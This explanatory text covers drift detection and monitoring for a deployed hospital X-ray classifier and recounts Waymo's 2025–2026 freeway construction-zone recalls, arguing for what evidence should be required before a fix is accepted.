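An X-ray has perhaps a million pixels, too many to test one by one. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared ways to reduce images to fewer numbers before testing. The method that worked best overall was to test the outputs of an already trained classifier. The experiments used small pictures and older networks, but the idea suits the hospital, whose system already gives every X-ray ten scores.

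To keep the total chance of a false alarm across ten tests below 5%, the hospital can allow each test only 0.5%, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With *n* reference films, *m* recent ones and a false-alarm rate α for each test, the limit is approximately

*D* > √(−ln(α/2)/2) × √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*))

The limit is 0.057 for 2,000 reference films and a week's 1,680 new ones. Suppose that 60% of the reference films scored 10 or less for fluid around the lungs, but only 52% of this week's did. The gap is 0.08, which is above the limit and triggers an alarm. With a single day's 240 films, the limit would be 0.118 and the same gap would not trigger one.

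With 100,000 films in each set, the test would raise an alarm for a gap of less than 1 point, which probably wouldn't affect any patient. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly tests would produce two or three a year and daily tests about 18. *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a method that addresses both problems. It raises an alarm only if the error rate has risen by more than a chosen amount, and it limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often staff run the test. But it needs correct answers for the recent cases, which a hospital may wait weeks to get.

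More recent work tries to separate harmless drift from harmful drift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when a change is too severe to adapt to. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore and colleagues, 2024) studied chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived. The classifier's measured performance did not reveal the change, but tests on the images and outputs did, so accuracy and drift need separate monitoring.

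Drift tests can also miss changes that only checking the diagnoses will reveal. If a new lung disease produces the same shadows as an old one, the X-rays and scores may look the same as before, although the correct diagnosis has changed.

#### Why a stable flag rate can mislead

Suppose an update to the portable X-ray machines changes the contrast of bedside films. The detector starts flagging harmless films, while the model becomes more confident about films it misreads. These are invented figures for 1,000 films.

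| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and wrong | 42 | 12 |
| Unflagged and wrong (silent failures) | 18 | 54 |

The flag rate is 10% in both months, but silent failures have tripled, so the steady rate is falsely reassuring. Some systems guarantee a steady rate, however the films change, by resetting the threshold every week to flag a fixed share of recent inputs.

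The hospital should therefore audit a random sample of unflagged films. If radiologists recheck 200 a month, about 3% of the unflagged films, they should expect about 4 errors at March's rate and 12 at September's. At March's rate, 12 or more errors would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 audits. The radiologists should not see the system's scores, which could sway them. A random sample will contain few films from small groups, so the hospital should check extra bedside films and report those results separately.

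### When to recalibrate, narrow or withdraw

Recalibration is enough if the system still ranks right outputs above wrong ones but its confidence is too high or too low. The hospital needs recent films with confirmed diagnoses, and has to choose the new threshold using some of them and test it on others.

If the errors are concentrated in a group that software can recognise in advance, the hospital should narrow the supported conditions. In the September example, it could withhold scores for bedside films from the updated machines and leave the rest of the service running. It then has to check that the restriction works and that the excluded patients don't wait longer.

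It should withdraw the system if errors appear across many groups, if nobody can find the cause of a serious one, or if a claim that the safety case depends on is no longer true. For example, the safety case may depend on radiologists soon reading the films the system misses. If the hospital cuts its night staff, that may no longer be true, even though the model hasn't changed.

Retraining a system creates a new version, which requires new evidence. Some systems keep learning from the data they process in use. Adelard considers assuring such systems infeasible in most cases, because the safety case would have to cover every way their behaviour might change.

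### Waymo's construction-zone recalls

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. According to its recall report to NHTSA, one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of planned closures and its response to them.

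On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said that the car sped up as it passed construction signs and that police chased it. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo paused its freeway rides.

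On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. According to the report, the cars may have entered construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The update was meant to correct both faults and to slow the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

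Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Public rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight new incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco the next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo tightened the cars' operating limits on 6 November. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

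California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in every other market the same day, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On 19 November it filed a new recall of 4,488 cars. As with the flood recall, the interim remedy was to keep the cars away from the hazard. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

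#### Waymo's reply and safety record

Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called them "largely isolated incidents". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a spokesperson describing the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The company is still testing on freeways outside California with trained specialists behind the wheel.

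Waymo's overall safety record is strong. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries (0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21) and 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data shows Waymo's crash rate falling.

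These figures are of little use for judging freeway driving, because the human benchmark excludes freeways. Crash statistics also omit cars that drive through a closed lane without hitting anything. The record is a good reason to let Waymo keep running on city streets, as California did, but it can't show that the June update worked.

#### What evidence a fix should need

The incursions continued after Waymo acted in April, in June and on 6 November. The recall report shows how little evidence a company has to publish before its cars return to the road. It covers what the update changed and when the cars received it, but not how many closures the updated cars had encountered or how often they had handled them correctly.

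A short period without incidents after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. The 13 incursions in the June recall happened on only three days, because one closure can affect several cars. Three such days in about six months of freeway service is an average of one every two months. If the update had changed nothing and these days came at random, Waymo would still have had a 37% chance of going the next two months without one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, it would have needed about six months without an incursion, or longer if it was running fewer freeway trips.

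Waymo could collect evidence faster by sending cars with specialists on board through many different closures. Having no incursions at 300 separate closures would support a claim that the cars fail at fewer than 1% of closures like those. If a specialist has to take over to prevent an incursion, that should count as a failure. Waymo should use closures that it did not use to develop the update.

The regulator should ask for separate results for each cause. An update that helps cars recognise cones may not help a car that recognises them but drives through them to avoid something else. The results should also cover lanes closed by patrol cars or construction vehicles, and include a count of needless stops, such as braking for a stray cone on an open freeway. If these tests go well, Waymo could return to one city first, and the trial would end if it passed a limit agreed in advance.

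The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It has not published how many tests it requires or what failure rate it would accept. Publishing these figures would let outsiders judge the decision and make it harder for either side to lower the standard later.

The same problem has arisen with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing, and reported that every affected car had received an update. NHTSA is now investigating whether that update failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A regulator should therefore accept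 a company's report that every car has been updated only as proof of installation, and keep the case open until the company shows that the cars behave differently.
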